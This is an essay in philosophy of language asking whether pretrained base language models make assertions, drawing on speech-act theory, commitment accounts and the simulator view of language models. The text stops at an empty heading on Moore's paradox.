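# Do pretrained base language models make assertions?

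## What is a base model, and what is an assertion?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in existing documents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines an assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. Base models produce large numbers of declarative sentences, nearly all of them grammatical and many of them true. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these sentences are assertions and, if so, whose assertions they are.

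The sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" can appear in different settings. A geography teacher writes it on the board. A novelist writes it as a character's line. A customer in a stationery shop writes it to test a pen. A base model completes it after someone types the first five words.

The sentence is the same, and true, in each case. The teacher asserts that Canberra is the capital, so her class could rightly complain if it weren't. The smuggler asserts it within the story, but the novelist doesn't. In the shop, nobody asserts anything. The base model's case is the hard one, and to judge it we need to explain how the sentence got onto the screen.

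### Predicting the next token

Language models work on chunks of text called tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes commas or parts of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens. According to Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, the list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, of which 30 to 40 per cent are parts of words.

Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token on its list comes next. These probabilities add up to 1. P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ) is the probability that the token wₙ₊₁ comes next after the tokens w₁, …, wₙ. The table shows invented probabilities for two prompts, with each city counted as one token for simplicity.

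| Next token | After: The capital of Australia is | After: Tom got every answer wrong. "The capital of Australia is |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Sydney | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| a | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| the | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Melbourne | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| all other tokens together | 0.13 | 0.11 |

To produce text, ordinary software outside the network draws one token at random according to these probabilities, so it has a 62% chance of drawing "Canberra" and a 9% chance of drawing "Sydney". Suppose that, after the plain prompt, it draws "Canberra". The software adds the word to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the network, which computes new probabilities for the token after "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A full stop might now get 0.55 and a comma 0.25. The software repeats this process until it reaches a length limit or draws a token that marks the end of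 a document. The text added after the prompt is the continuation. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of each token drawn, so "Canberra" followed by a full stop has a probability of 0.62 × 0.55, or about 0.34.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes the alternatives as a tree in which each possible token starts a branch that another run could follow. In a hundred runs of the plain prompt, about nine of the continuations will begin with "Sydney", even though the network is the same each time.

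The Tom column is a warning against reading these numbers as the network's opinion about Australia. Australia is the same in both columns. The document is different, and in a story about a boy who gets every answer wrong, the likely next word is a wrong answer. (Whether a probability might itself be a claim, about text rather than about Australia, is a separate matter.)

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the network over hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens of text, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), and keep adjusting it so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Most companies keep the make-up of that text private. Dolma, a corpus whose contents are public, holds three trillion tokens, and Barolo reports that 85.3 per cent of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Those pages include encyclopedia entries, adverts, quarrels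 and fan fiction, and the network is trained to predict all of it in the same way, whether or not it is true.

The fact that a base model predicts tokens does not by itself show that it asserts nothing. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) observes that one could also call the network a mere number cruncher, since everything it does is arithmetic. Anyone who thinks "next-token predictor" is the better description already accepts that a low-level description can be true and still leave something out, so they need a reason to reject higher-level descriptions. Likewise, a person who talks is moving air, and is sometimes also asserting something. How a sentence was produced matters a great deal to whether it is an assertion, but an argument that base models make no assertions needs more premises than the fact that they predict the next token.

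### What post-training adds

Few people have used a base model, and those who do may find its output odd. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a base model that, when asked for the capital of France, may respond with "What is the capital of Germany?" A page of quiz questions would continue the same way, with another question.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is still next-token training, but on a much smaller collection of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. The developers then train the model on preferences, adjusting it towards answers that people prefer when comparing pairs, or that a second network trained on such comparisons scores highly. Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning, with rewards for solving problems or finishing tasks. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026),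 pretraining leaves a network able to play many characters by predicting what each would say, and post-training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful and honest "AI Assistant".

Most people never use a base model because the well-known chat products have all gone through post-training. But anyone with the hardware can run one. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 each come in a base version and a chat version, and Barolo lists both among the models whose weights (the learned numbers inside the network) are free to download.

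*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a small experiment from earlier work by Marks and colleagues that compares the base and post-trained versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt breaks off where a user is about to type how a coin fell, and one of the two outcomes leads to a harmless task. The base version gave the outcomes even odds, as one should for a coin, while the post-trained version put substantially more probability on whichever outcome led to the harmless task. One example with one model proves little in general, but it illustrates what is commonly meant by calling base models neutral predictors. Whether post-training also leads a model to make assertions is a harder question, better addressed once the base model's own case is clear.

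### Meaning and force

The teacher, the novelist and the customer with the pen each wrote a sentence with the same meaning, but they did different things with it. Philosophers of language call what a sentence means its content, and what someone does with it its force. The idea of assertoric force comes from Gottlob Frege, and J. L. Austin later built the general theory of speech acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, an order or a threat, with no change in what the words mean. Different kinds of sentence can also share a content. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" all have the content that the door is shut, but the speaker asks about it with the first, commands it with the second and asserts it with the third.

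Declarative sentences often occur without assertoric force. Force is easy to overlook in these sentences because they are normally used to make assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion illustrates Frege's point with "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street". Someone who asserts this has not asserted that it is raining, even though the sentence contains the words "it is raining".

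A sentence can also be true and still lack assertoric force. Someone testing a microphone in a windowless room might say "It's raining" when it happens to be raining outside. She has said something true without asserting it. Stating the force explicitly doesn't supply it either, since a person who mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in his sleep has made no promise. Similarly, a suitable prompt will get a base model to produce "I hereby assert that the capital of Australia is Canberra", but the extra words only add content, and we still have to ask whether the longer sentence has assertoric force.

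Readers take a declarative sentence as an assertion unless its context, such as a stage or quotation marks, shows that it isn't one. Base models also produce declarative sentences, and once someone copies one out of the window where it appeared, it has no surrounding context to show that it shouldn't be read as an assertion.

### Saying, asserting, informing, lying, deceiving

Everyday talk runs several acts together here. Short definitions keep them apart:

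- To say that Canberra is the capital is to produce words that mean that Canberra is the capital.
- To assert it is to put it forward as true.
- To inform someone of it is to leave them knowing it when they did not know it before.
- To lie is, on the traditional definition, to state to someone what one believes to be false, with the intention that they believe it.
- To deceive someone is to cause them, on purpose, to have a false belief, one that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

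Saying something requires less than asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* points out that "She said that she would be more punctual" leaves open whether she was predicting, promising or practising lines from a play. If producing English sentences is enough for saying something, a base model easily qualifies. Some philosophers, such as Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, require more. Under their 1977 definition, people make a statement only if they intend an audience to recognise that they are using the words in a standard way (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, 2008). It is far from clear that a base model intends anything. Even the meaning of a model's words is in dispute, as the survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) records. But for questions about force, such as whether a sentence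 is used to predict or to promise, it is enough that the sentence is in English and has its usual meaning.

A speaker can assert something without informing anyone. If Bill announces that the station is closed, thinking Lisa is still in the room when she has already left, he has asserted that it is closed, but he has not told Lisa, let alone informed her. People can also be informed without anyone asserting anything, as when they learn the temperature from a thermometer. So the fact that a reader learns something from a base model's text does not show that anybody asserted it.

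Lying and deceiving are also different, and either can happen without the other. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false. By bad luck, the comrade is there. Ibbieta has lied even though what he said is true, and he has not deceived his interrogators about where the man was. In Kant's example, someone who wants to catch a thief packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, and deceives the thief without saying anything.

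Philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. The traditional definition in the list requires it. Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke drop this requirement and define a lie as an assertion of something the speaker believes to be false. Thomas Carson, who also rejects the requirement, describes a student who cheated but tells the dean he did not. The student knows that the dean punishes only those who confess, and he does not care whether the dean believes him. Carson counts this as a lie. Some critics reply that the student does intend to deceive, and others that he is not vouching for what he says.

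On any view in that dispute, a lie requires more than falsehood. When the sampled word is "Sydney", the result is false and may well mislead a reader. But it is a lie only if a speaker vouches for the words or wants someone to believe them, and that speaker's own beliefs don't match them.

### What more does assertion take?

"Putting forward as true" is only a rough definition of assertion, because it relies on the notion it is meant to explain. It is also too broad. An out-of-date label on a bottle still presents the contents as whisky, in a way, and a guess presents its content as true but is weaker than an assertion. Philosophers try to say what else an assertion requires. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) sorts their accounts into four groups, which identify assertions by the norms that govern them, their effects, their causes, or the commitments that go with them.

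A slightly finer division is useful for a base model. Assertion might be defined by the speaker's intentions towards an audience, the belief the speaker expresses, the commitment the speaker takes on, the norm the utterance has to meet, the function that utterances of that kind serve, or the addition the utterance proposes to the common ground, meaning what the parties to a conversation take for granted. Nearly all of these accounts lead to the same conclusions about the teacher and the pen, so we can't use those cases to choose between them.

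This disagreement may be only about a word. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) illustrates the suspicion with an airport announcement. If the announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why is it not one when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker? One could concede that assertion requires intentions, call the computer's version "quasi-assertion", and still rely on it to catch a plane. On this view, the distinction is only terminological unless assertion and quasi-assertion also differ as ways of passing on knowledge.

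That seems to be the right test. It also shows how different the loudspeaker is from a base model. The airport set up its computer to announce gates, gives it the correct gates, and is accountable to passengers when the computer announces a wrong one. No organization does these things for a base model on its own.

### The network and the simulated speaker

So far "the base model" has meant whatever produced the sentence, which includes two things that might be making the assertion. One is the network, which takes a text and computes probabilities for the next token. The other is the simulated speaker, the author or character whose words the continuation appears to be.

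With the Tom prompt, the simulated speaker and the network are easy to tell apart. Tom is the speaker, and within his story he asserts, perhaps sincerely, that the capital is Sydney. The network gave "Sydney" a high probability because it was a likely word for Tom to say. Attributing Tom's belief to the network would be like attributing the smuggler's belief to the novelist. With the plain prompt, the speaker is harder to identify because nothing introduces one. The text still reads as if someone in particular wrote it, perhaps an encyclopedia writer or a quiz setter, but which one may not become clear for another few sentences, or may differ from one run to the next.

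*Role-Play with Large Language Models* draws much the same distinction, between a simulator and the characters it generates, called "simulacra". Its simulator includes the sampling software and the user interface as well as the network. The paper also denies that the simulator has any beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, but this is a further claim that needs its own defence, and one can accept the distinction without it.

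The novelist is a good comparison up to a point. She can assert things in her own voice, apart from her characters, as when she tells her editor that the manuscript will be late. The dispute is over whether a network can also assert things in a voice of its own.

The distinction between the network and the characters it produces is sharpest in base models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) notes that post-training usually trains only the Assistant's outputs, which sets the Assistant apart from other characters and may change how the network is related to it. It also found that post-trained models are better than base models at distinguishing contexts in which they are generating text as the Assistant from those in which they are only taking text in. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites earlier findings that some post-trained models can recognise text they generated, while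 base models cannot. Failing to recognise a text doesn't show that one never asserted it, since people forget letters they wrote. Still, the base models' failure fits the view that no character's words belong to the network more than any other character's do.

Sometimes a person is also involved. If a travel writer pastes the continuation into a guidebook, she asserts that Canberra is the capital, wherever she got the words. The question here is whether the network asserts anything when it produces the sentence, before anyone uses it. Simulated speakers assert things inside their texts, but this is no more controversial than saying that characters in novels do. "The model", without qualification, therefore means the network.

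## Why think a base model commits itself to nothing it writes?

When the geography teacher writes on the board that Canberra is the capital of Australia, she becomes answerable for it. She owes a reason to a pupil who doubts her, she can't go on to teach that the capital is Sydney, and she has to take the sentence back if it turns out to be wrong. Philosophers call this liability commitment, and some of them define assertion by it. According to a common argument, a base model takes on no commitment to anything in its continuations:

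1. Training fits a base model to continue documents.
2. A model fitted in this way continues a false document as readily as a true one.
3. Anything that would produce a sentence as readily if it were false as if it were true does not stand behind it.
4. Therefore, a base model does not stand behind the sentences it produces.

The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 3, which is easy to leave out because it sounds obvious. Premise 3 also needs more defence than the other two.

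### What a prompt asks for

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, explains the opening premise by considering what people ask for when they type a prompt. On his account, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets "Neil Armstrong" has really asked which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. He says the same of "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". A model will probably continue it with "the Shire", which is true only in Tolkien's novel. The difference between fact and fiction matters to readers, but the network performs the same operation on both prompts. *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which Shanahan wrote with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, describes what a language model does in much the same terms.

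The training procedure supports this description. At each point in a training document, software computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty depends only on p and not on which city is Australia's capital, so if p was 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) both for "Canberra" in an encyclopedia and for "Sydney" in the story about Tom.

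*Simulators*, an essay posted in September 2022 by a writer using the name janus, points out that nobody samples text from the network during this training or judges the consequences of what it would have written. When a child tells people that Australia's capital is Sydney, someone soon corrects her. A base model gets no such correction in training, which only penalizes it for predicting other people's documents badly.

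Truth still makes a difference to the network, but only because it helps in predicting what people wrote. A network that gave "Canberra" a low probability would do badly on many encyclopedia pages, and janus notes that a better model of the world helps in predicting something like the year in a timestamp.

### One question in three documents

Suppose someone wants to know what the white trails behind aircraft consist of. They are mostly ice crystals, which form when water vapour from the engines freezes. She gives a base model the words "The white trails behind aircraft consist of" in three contexts: at the start of an encyclopedia entry on aviation, in a post on a forum whose members believe that governments spray the population from the air, and in a quiz after the heading "Common mistakes, no. 14". The probabilities in the table are invented.

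| Next token | Encyclopedia | Conspiracy forum | Quiz of common mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| water | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| chemicals | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| smoke | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| all other tokens together | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

If the software picks the most likely token each time, the simulated encyclopedia writer asserts something true and the simulated forum member asserts something false. The simulated quiz setter writes that the trails consist of smoke but doesn't assert it, since the heading presents the sentence as a mistake. The network has done the same thing in all three cases, and done it well by the standard of its training, since even "smoke", which is wrong about aircraft, is the right continuation for the quiz.

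The example supports premise 2, but "as readily" needs qualifying. With no text before the sentence, the network would probably favor "ice" or "water", because more documents contain those completions. This preference need not be the network's own opinion, revealed by removing the context, because a bare sentence is a context too. Sentences of that kind, with no introduction, are typical of textbooks and encyclopedias. Even with an empty prompt, the network produces the opening of some document, so no prompt shows what it would say when it isn't continuing anything.

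The premise should therefore be that the truth of a sentence affects its probability only by affecting how the text is likely to continue. This seems right for a network that has learned its task well. A network might also represent internally which sentences are true, whatever the document. But that would be evidence about something like belief, and a person can believe something without asserting it.

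### Indifference to truth is not enough

Premise 3 is false as it stands, because a speaker can be committed to a claim without caring whether it is true. Suppose a car salesman tells a customer that a car has had one careful owner, and he would have said so whatever its history. He is still committed to the claim. The customer can ask for the papers, and if the car has had five owners, she can ask for her money back.

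Unlike the network, the salesman speaks in his own voice when he tells the customer about the car, and she can come back tomorrow and find him again. The argument is stronger if it rests on this difference. People commit themselves to what they say in their own voice, and no sentence in a continuation is in the network's own voice. The network's indifference to truth is then evidence that it has no such voice, since we would expect a network with its own voice to keep to at least some claims across documents.

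### Role play without a player

The best-known case for saying that a base model has no voice of its own begins with *Simulators*. In the essay, janus compares the network to the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course, even though they governed every movement of the pen. Another student passes under the same laws. In the same way, janus argues, a wrong answer in a continuation belongs to the character who gives it and not to GPT. (GPT is OpenAI's family of language models, and janus uses the name for any model of this type that learned by predicting tokens.)

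The analogy is imperfect, as janus admits. The laws of physics contain no information about Australia, whereas much of what the characters know has to come from the network's weights. But something can store information without asserting it. An encyclopedia, for example, doesn't vouch for its entries, although the people who wrote and published it may.

The essay considers the suggestion, which it attributes to the writer Gwern, that there might be a player behind the characters who cares only about playing them well. It rejects this as an extra hypothesis without evidence. A player who valued correct prediction should want to make text easier to predict, for instance by steering stories towards repetitive passages. Training gives the network no reason to do this, because its outputs never influence the text it has to predict. This is a good reason to doubt that the network has a goal of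 predicting well. However, the argument is based on how training works and has no experimental support, and it doesn't rule out every other attitude that a network might carry from one document to another.

In 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models* adopted the essay's vocabulary and applied it to chatbots built on base models. It compares such a chatbot to an improvising actor, who finds out who his character is as the scene goes on instead of knowing from the start, as he would in a scripted play. The network's character is even less settled, because the text so far always fits many possible characters.

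The paper illustrates this with twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot is meant to think of the object, and it answers that the object is alive, has fur and would fit in a shoebox. The player gives up, and the chatbot says it was a hamster. The player then regenerates the last response, and this time the chatbot says it was a mole. Both fit all the answers. The conversation before the last response was the same both times, so if the chatbot had picked a hamster at the start, it should have named a hamster again. According to the paper, the chatbot never picked an object; it made each answer fit the earlier ones, which left a shrinking set of possible objects.

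The paper reports no trials of the game, and although its stated subject is base models, its example of a chatbot is ChatGPT, which has been post-trained. It also mentions that the problem is easy to avoid by letting the system write the object down in hidden notes. Still, one would expect this result from any system that draws its answers from probabilities computed afresh from the text.

The lack of a secret object doesn't by itself show a lack of commitment. A person can cheat at twenty questions by answering with no object in mind, and her answers still bind her. If she has said that it has fur, she can't later say it was a trout. The example matters for commitment because the paper goes on to compare the secret object to the speaker. The person who cheats is the same person throughout the game, but a network's speaker is as unsettled as the object, and regenerating the text may produce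 a different speaker. The paper concludes that a base model has no "true authentic voice". Users who coax a chatbot into threats or abuse have found only that the training text includes people who threaten and abuse, not an authentic voice.

### The actor, the novelist, the copyist and the person quoting

People often say or write things without committing themselves to them. Defenders of the argument compare the base model to these people, but none of the comparisons fits completely.

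The fullest account of how someone can write statements without committing to them is about novelists. *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, by the philosopher John Searle (1975), compares a *New York Times* report with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*. The reporter commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it. She must also be able to give evidence for it, and it should not already be obvious to everyone concerned. If she breaks one of these rules, readers can complain that her report is false, insincere, unfounded or pointless. None of these complaints would make sense when Murdoch writes that a lieutenant pottered in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916. In Searle's view, she is pretending to make assertions, without any wish to deceive. Her words keep their ordinary meanings, but the conventions of fiction suspend the rules that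 would otherwise bind her.

The no-commitment argument needs such a case, but Searle's explanation of it doesn't apply to the network. He holds that people pretend only if they intend to, and that an author's intentions, never the wording, make a text fiction. If a network has no intentions, it can't pretend to assert, so its short stories aren't fiction in Searle's sense, and its encyclopedia entries aren't reporting either. The conventions are also missing, because Murdoch's readers know they are holding a novel, while a continuation may look exactly like the newspaper report.

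When an actor playing Tom says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, nobody in the audience holds him to it. But the actor has his own views, which he sets aside for the role and can return to at any time. If part of the set catches fire, he can stop playing Tom and tell everyone to leave. A base model has no comparable way to stop performing and speak for itself. If its continuation includes an actor breaking off to warn the audience, the model has predicted that warning as part of the document, like the rest of the text.

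A medieval monk copying out a heretical treatise is a better comparison for a network that produces text without regard to whether it is true. The monk reproduces the treatise's errors as carefully as its truths, and a reader who objects to the doctrine should object to the heretic, who asserted it. The comparison fails because a network's continuation usually has no original whose author asserted what it says. The continuation resembles things people have written, but often nobody has written that exact sentence before, so a reader who objects to it may find no author to hold responsible.

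Quotation has a similar difficulty. Someone who writes *The minister said, "The bridge is safe"* isn't committed to the bridge being safe, but she is committed to the minister having said so. If we treated a continuation as a quotation, there would usually be nobody it quotes. The writer could say only that this is how a minister would talk, but then she would be making a prediction about ministers.

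Ghostwriting may be a closer comparison. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies AI assistants that promise things they can't deliver, and its instructions for finding such promises exclude any in a text the assistant drafted for someone else. If an assistant drafts a cover letter containing the words "I will follow up next week", the promise doesn't count as the assistant's. This distinction is possible because an assistant also addresses the user directly, outside the letter. Everything a base model writes has the same status as the letter. The comparison still fails in one respect, because a ghostwriter has a client who will sign the letter and become answerable for it, while a base model's continuation often has no client.

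### Contradiction and consistency

People contradict themselves too. A man might tell his doctor that he hardly drinks and his friends that he drinks heavily, and we don't conclude that he has asserted nothing. So conflicting outputs alone don't show that a base model asserts nothing.

But the man's two statements conflict because both are his. His doctor can confront him with what he told his friends, and he then has to give up one statement or explain it away. When the network writes in one continuation that the trails are ice and in another that they are chemicals, the conflict is between an encyclopedia writer and a forum poster. Neither has anything to explain, because neither made the other's claim. Whether the network has something to explain depends on whether both claims were its own, and counting its contradictions can't settle whether they were.

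Within a single text, a continuation also usually stays consistent with what came before. Once the software has drawn "Canberra", the next paragraph is likely to put Australia's parliament there too. This looks like a speaker keeping to her word, but the network computes its probabilities from the text alone, which is the same whether the software drew a word or a person typed it. If someone stops the software, replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" and starts it again, the continuation will tend to put the parliament in Sydney, or do whatever else documents do after such a sentence. A person whose words were changed this way would protest that she never said Sydney.

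A base model can keep several speakers consistent in the same dialogue. It can continue an argument between a pilot and a member of a conspiracy forum for pages, with each holding to a different view of the white trails that planes leave. If keeping to a claim were enough to commit the model to it, the model would be committed to both sides. And if the document is the testimony of a witness who keeps changing his story, a good continuation will have him change it again.

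A model doesn't need to have picked a secret word to answer questions about it consistently. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark based on twenty questions, the model must pick a word from a fixed list and answer questions about it, and it loses as soon as its answers contradict each other. The game has no test of whether it picked a word, so a player who never chose one would never lose as long as all their answers together fit at least one word on the list.

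### Settling on an answer before giving it

Some recent experiments seem to find commitment inside the model, before it gives its answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had a small post-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, work out whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to write five lines, with the verdict, yes or no, in the last. At each token before the verdict, the researchers computed how probable the model made each answer and took the difference of the logarithms:

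δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

δ is positive when the model makes yes more probable than no, and negative when it makes no more probable. At δ = 2, yes is about 7.4 times as probable as no, or 88 per cent against 12 if those are the only options. Zhang and colleagues date the model's commitment to the earliest point where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the model doesn't switch to the other answer before the verdict.

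On average this point came 17 tokens before the verdict. In variants that changed the wording, the answer words or the sum, the average lead was 17 to 31 tokens, and the verdict came after about 37 to 54 tokens. A replication that controlled the answer format more strictly found a shorter but still positive lead. In all the main runs the model picked the most probable token every time, so the results don't show what happens under ordinary random sampling.

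The model correctly identified the larger of two sums only 84 per cent of the time. In eight of the wrong runs, its answer was also fixed early, about 19 tokens ahead on average. The measure therefore tracks what the model will write, whether true or false, and Zhang and colleagues deny that it measures belief in any general sense.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses "commitment" similarly, for the point in an agent's written reasoning after which its preferred action no longer changes. The preferred action switched an average of 6.0 times before that point, which typically came around the middle of the reasoning.

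These findings are about when a preference among outputs becomes stable. The definition of δ doesn't depend on post-training, so a base model could show the same pattern, and we can suppose that it does. In the quiz of common mistakes, the model's preference for "smoke" might become stable several tokens before the word appears. That would not commit the model to a view about aircraft, just as a novelist can plan the butler's confession many chapters ahead without committing herself to his guilt.

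A speaker can also be committed, in the philosophers' sense, without having settled early on what to say. A quiz show contestant who blurts out an answer is bound by it, even if she was wavering until she spoke. Her commitment begins when she speaks, which is when the measurement of δ stops.

The two senses also differ in whether a commitment can be broken. The teacher's commitment obliges her to take back a sentence that turns out to be false, and she breaks it if she refuses. Zhang and colleagues measure when a model's answer becomes stable, so a model can't break a commitment in their sense. If δ later favoured the other answer, then by definition the model had not yet committed.

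*Making AI Intelligible* gives a version of the philosophers' notion on which someone who asserts a claim is committed to withdrawing it if it is shown to be false. One can test this on a base model by adding, after its sentence about chemicals, a reply in which another forum member proves that the trails are ice. The model may continue with a retraction or with abuse, which could well be more likely on such a forum. Either way, it is the simulated speaker who has kept or broken the commitment. The network's weights haven't changed, and if it is given the original post again, it assigns "chemicals" the same probability as before.

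## What do theories of assertion say about a base model's text?

Commitment is only one of the things philosophers have taken assertion to require, so someone who rejects the commitment account might still find another theory on which a base model asserts that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, describe most of the candidate theories while asking whether chatbots can assert. They are writing about post-trained systems like ChatGPT and Claude, and some of their points in favour of chatbot assertion don't apply to base models.

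### Intentions towards an audience

Paul Grice's account, which dates from 1957, requires three intentions:

1. The speaker intends the hearer to believe something.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise this intention.
3. The speaker intends the hearer to believe it partly because the hearer has recognised the intention.

The third condition separates telling from showing. Suppose a boy shows his mother his swollen ankle. He wants her to believe that he is hurt and to recognize that he wants this, but she can tell he is hurt from the ankle alone, whatever he intends. If he rings her from school and says "I've hurt my ankle", she has to rely only on his word.

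A base model seems to fail the first condition. Its input contains a text but no hearer, apart from any people the text mentions, and the network computes the same thing whether or not anyone will read the output. People also write things that nobody ever reads, but they have a reader in mind. A network that is good at continuing a con man's patter may well represent what he wants his victim to believe, but representing his intention doesn't give the network one of its own.

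Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right ones. Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that widely accepted views about meaning imply that a model's words are meaningless, but treats this as a puzzle, since it can be more rational to trust a bot than a person. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a base model doesn't even say that Canberra is the capital, let alone assert it. The other theories are therefore worth considering only if we grant that its sentences have their usual meanings.

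Grice's conditions are probably too strict for people. A defendant who repeats "I wasn't there" to a judge whose mind is made up may have no hope of persuading the judge, but she is still asserting that she wasn't there. She does intend to say something, unlike the ants in Williams and Bayne's example, which happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The ants assert nothing, partly because they don't intend to produce speech. A base model doesn't produce its sentences by accident, as the ants do, so one might hope to find something other than an intention that makes them assertions.

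### Belief and the decision to speak

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described an imaginary machine as making assertions. He said the word "assertion" needed heavy scare quotes here, because our concept of assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe".

The speaker needs to be able to believe or disbelieve what she says, and to choose whether her words match her belief. She doesn't have to believe what she asserts, since liars assert things too. The geography teacher could have kept quiet about Canberra or lied about it.

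Experiments that look inside the network are needed to tell whether a base model has anything like beliefs. Even if it does, and it believes that the white trails behind aircraft are ice, we would need some sign of a decision to count its text as assertion. A person with that belief who wrote "ice" in the encyclopedia and "smoke" in the quiz of common mistakes would be expressing the belief in the first and knowingly departing from it in the second. The network's outputs differ only because the documents differ. Drawing the token is an even worse candidate for a decision, because the sampling software uses only the probabilities.

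A person writing the quiz also chooses "smoke" because of the document she is writing, but she does so while comparing it with what she takes to be the right answer. A network might make a similar comparison, since the right answer helps to predict a plausible mistake. If so, it would be using its belief to predict what a quiz setter would write, rather than deciding whether to reveal that belief. Training gives us no reason to expect such a decision, though it doesn't rule one out.

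### The other party to the conversation

Robert Stalnaker's account, from the 1970s, puts less weight on the speaker's state of mind and more on what the utterance adds to the common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take for granted. Let C be the set of possible situations in which everything in the common ground is true. Someone who asserts p proposes to replace C with a smaller set:

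C′ = C ∩ p

Here p stands for the set of situations in which p is true. If a couple planning a holiday don't know whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, C contains situations of both kinds. When one says that it is Canberra and the other doesn't object, C no longer contains the Sydney situations. From then on, either can mention "the parliament in Canberra" without explaining.

If a base model continues the couple's dialogue, the couple will tend to take Canberra for granted in the later lines too. But only the couple in the dialogue share that common ground. The woman at the keyboard doesn't, even if she wrote one of the parts. When she types a question as dialogue and leaves the software running, a base model will often write the answer and then her next question. Someone who was proposing the answer to her would leave it to her to accept it.

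On commitment accounts, assertion also requires another party. According to Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994), a person who asserts something takes on responsibility for justifying it and licenses her hearers to repeat it. A pupil who repeats his teacher's claim that Canberra is the capital can refer anyone who challenges him to the teacher. Williams and Bayne, who cite Brandom and Neri Marsili among others, find that advanced chatbots are impressively good at defending, explaining and withdrawing their claims, and count this as a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously.

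In a base model's text, only the simulated speakers do these things. If someone takes herself to be licensed to repeat a sentence from a continuation and a friend challenges it, she has nobody to refer the friend to, and running the network again may produce a different author with the opposite view. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* emphasises that the commitments people take on in speech are directed at someone, and notes that most researchers fill the responsibility gap by making the chatbot's owners responsible. This works poorly when someone has downloaded a base model to her own computer, because she is then both owner and reader and would owe the justification to herself.

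### A rule that has to be in force

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), identifies assertion by the rule that one must assert p only if one knows p. Other philosophers prefer a rule that requires belief, justification or truth. Many of them hold that the rule makes assertion what it is, as the rules of chess make chess what it is. Peter Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, adds that people can play chess only if its rules are in force, and that likewise nobody can assert anything unless the rule of assertion is in force and applies to the utterance.

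Williamson's rule is that one must assert only what one knows. Only an assertion can break this rule, as a liar's does. Similarly, someone who moves a rook diagonally while dusting a chessboard hasn't cheated, because she isn't playing. So even if a base model knows nothing, it doesn't follow that it breaks the rule or that it asserts nothing. We first have to establish whether its sentences are assertions at all.

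Training does apply one standard to the network, which is to give high probability to whatever token comes next. This may not count as a rule that the network is under, but if it does, "smoke" is the right output in the quiz and "ice" is the wrong one. Yet anyone who asserted that the trails are smoke would break Williamson's rule, as well as any rule that requires truth. A network can therefore meet the standard of its training perfectly while producing sentences that would break every rule of assertion if they were assertions.

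*Are language models rational?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the rules for degrees of belief, such as the rule that a person's confidence that it will rain and her confidence that it won't should add up to 1. It argues that such rules don't in general apply to a pretrained model, which only models how words are distributed in texts, but that they do apply to models fine-tuned for truthfulness. The reasoning seems right for pretrained models. A network might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 after "Will it rain?" in one novel and after "Will it stay dry?" in another, and neither probability is a mistake if people in such novels talk that way.

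According to Williams and Bayne's survey, the rule of assertion might apply to a speaker because she understands it, because she intentionally commits herself to it, or because others can sanction her for breaking it. Researchers have recently tested language models for something close to understanding the rule.

### Moore's paradox

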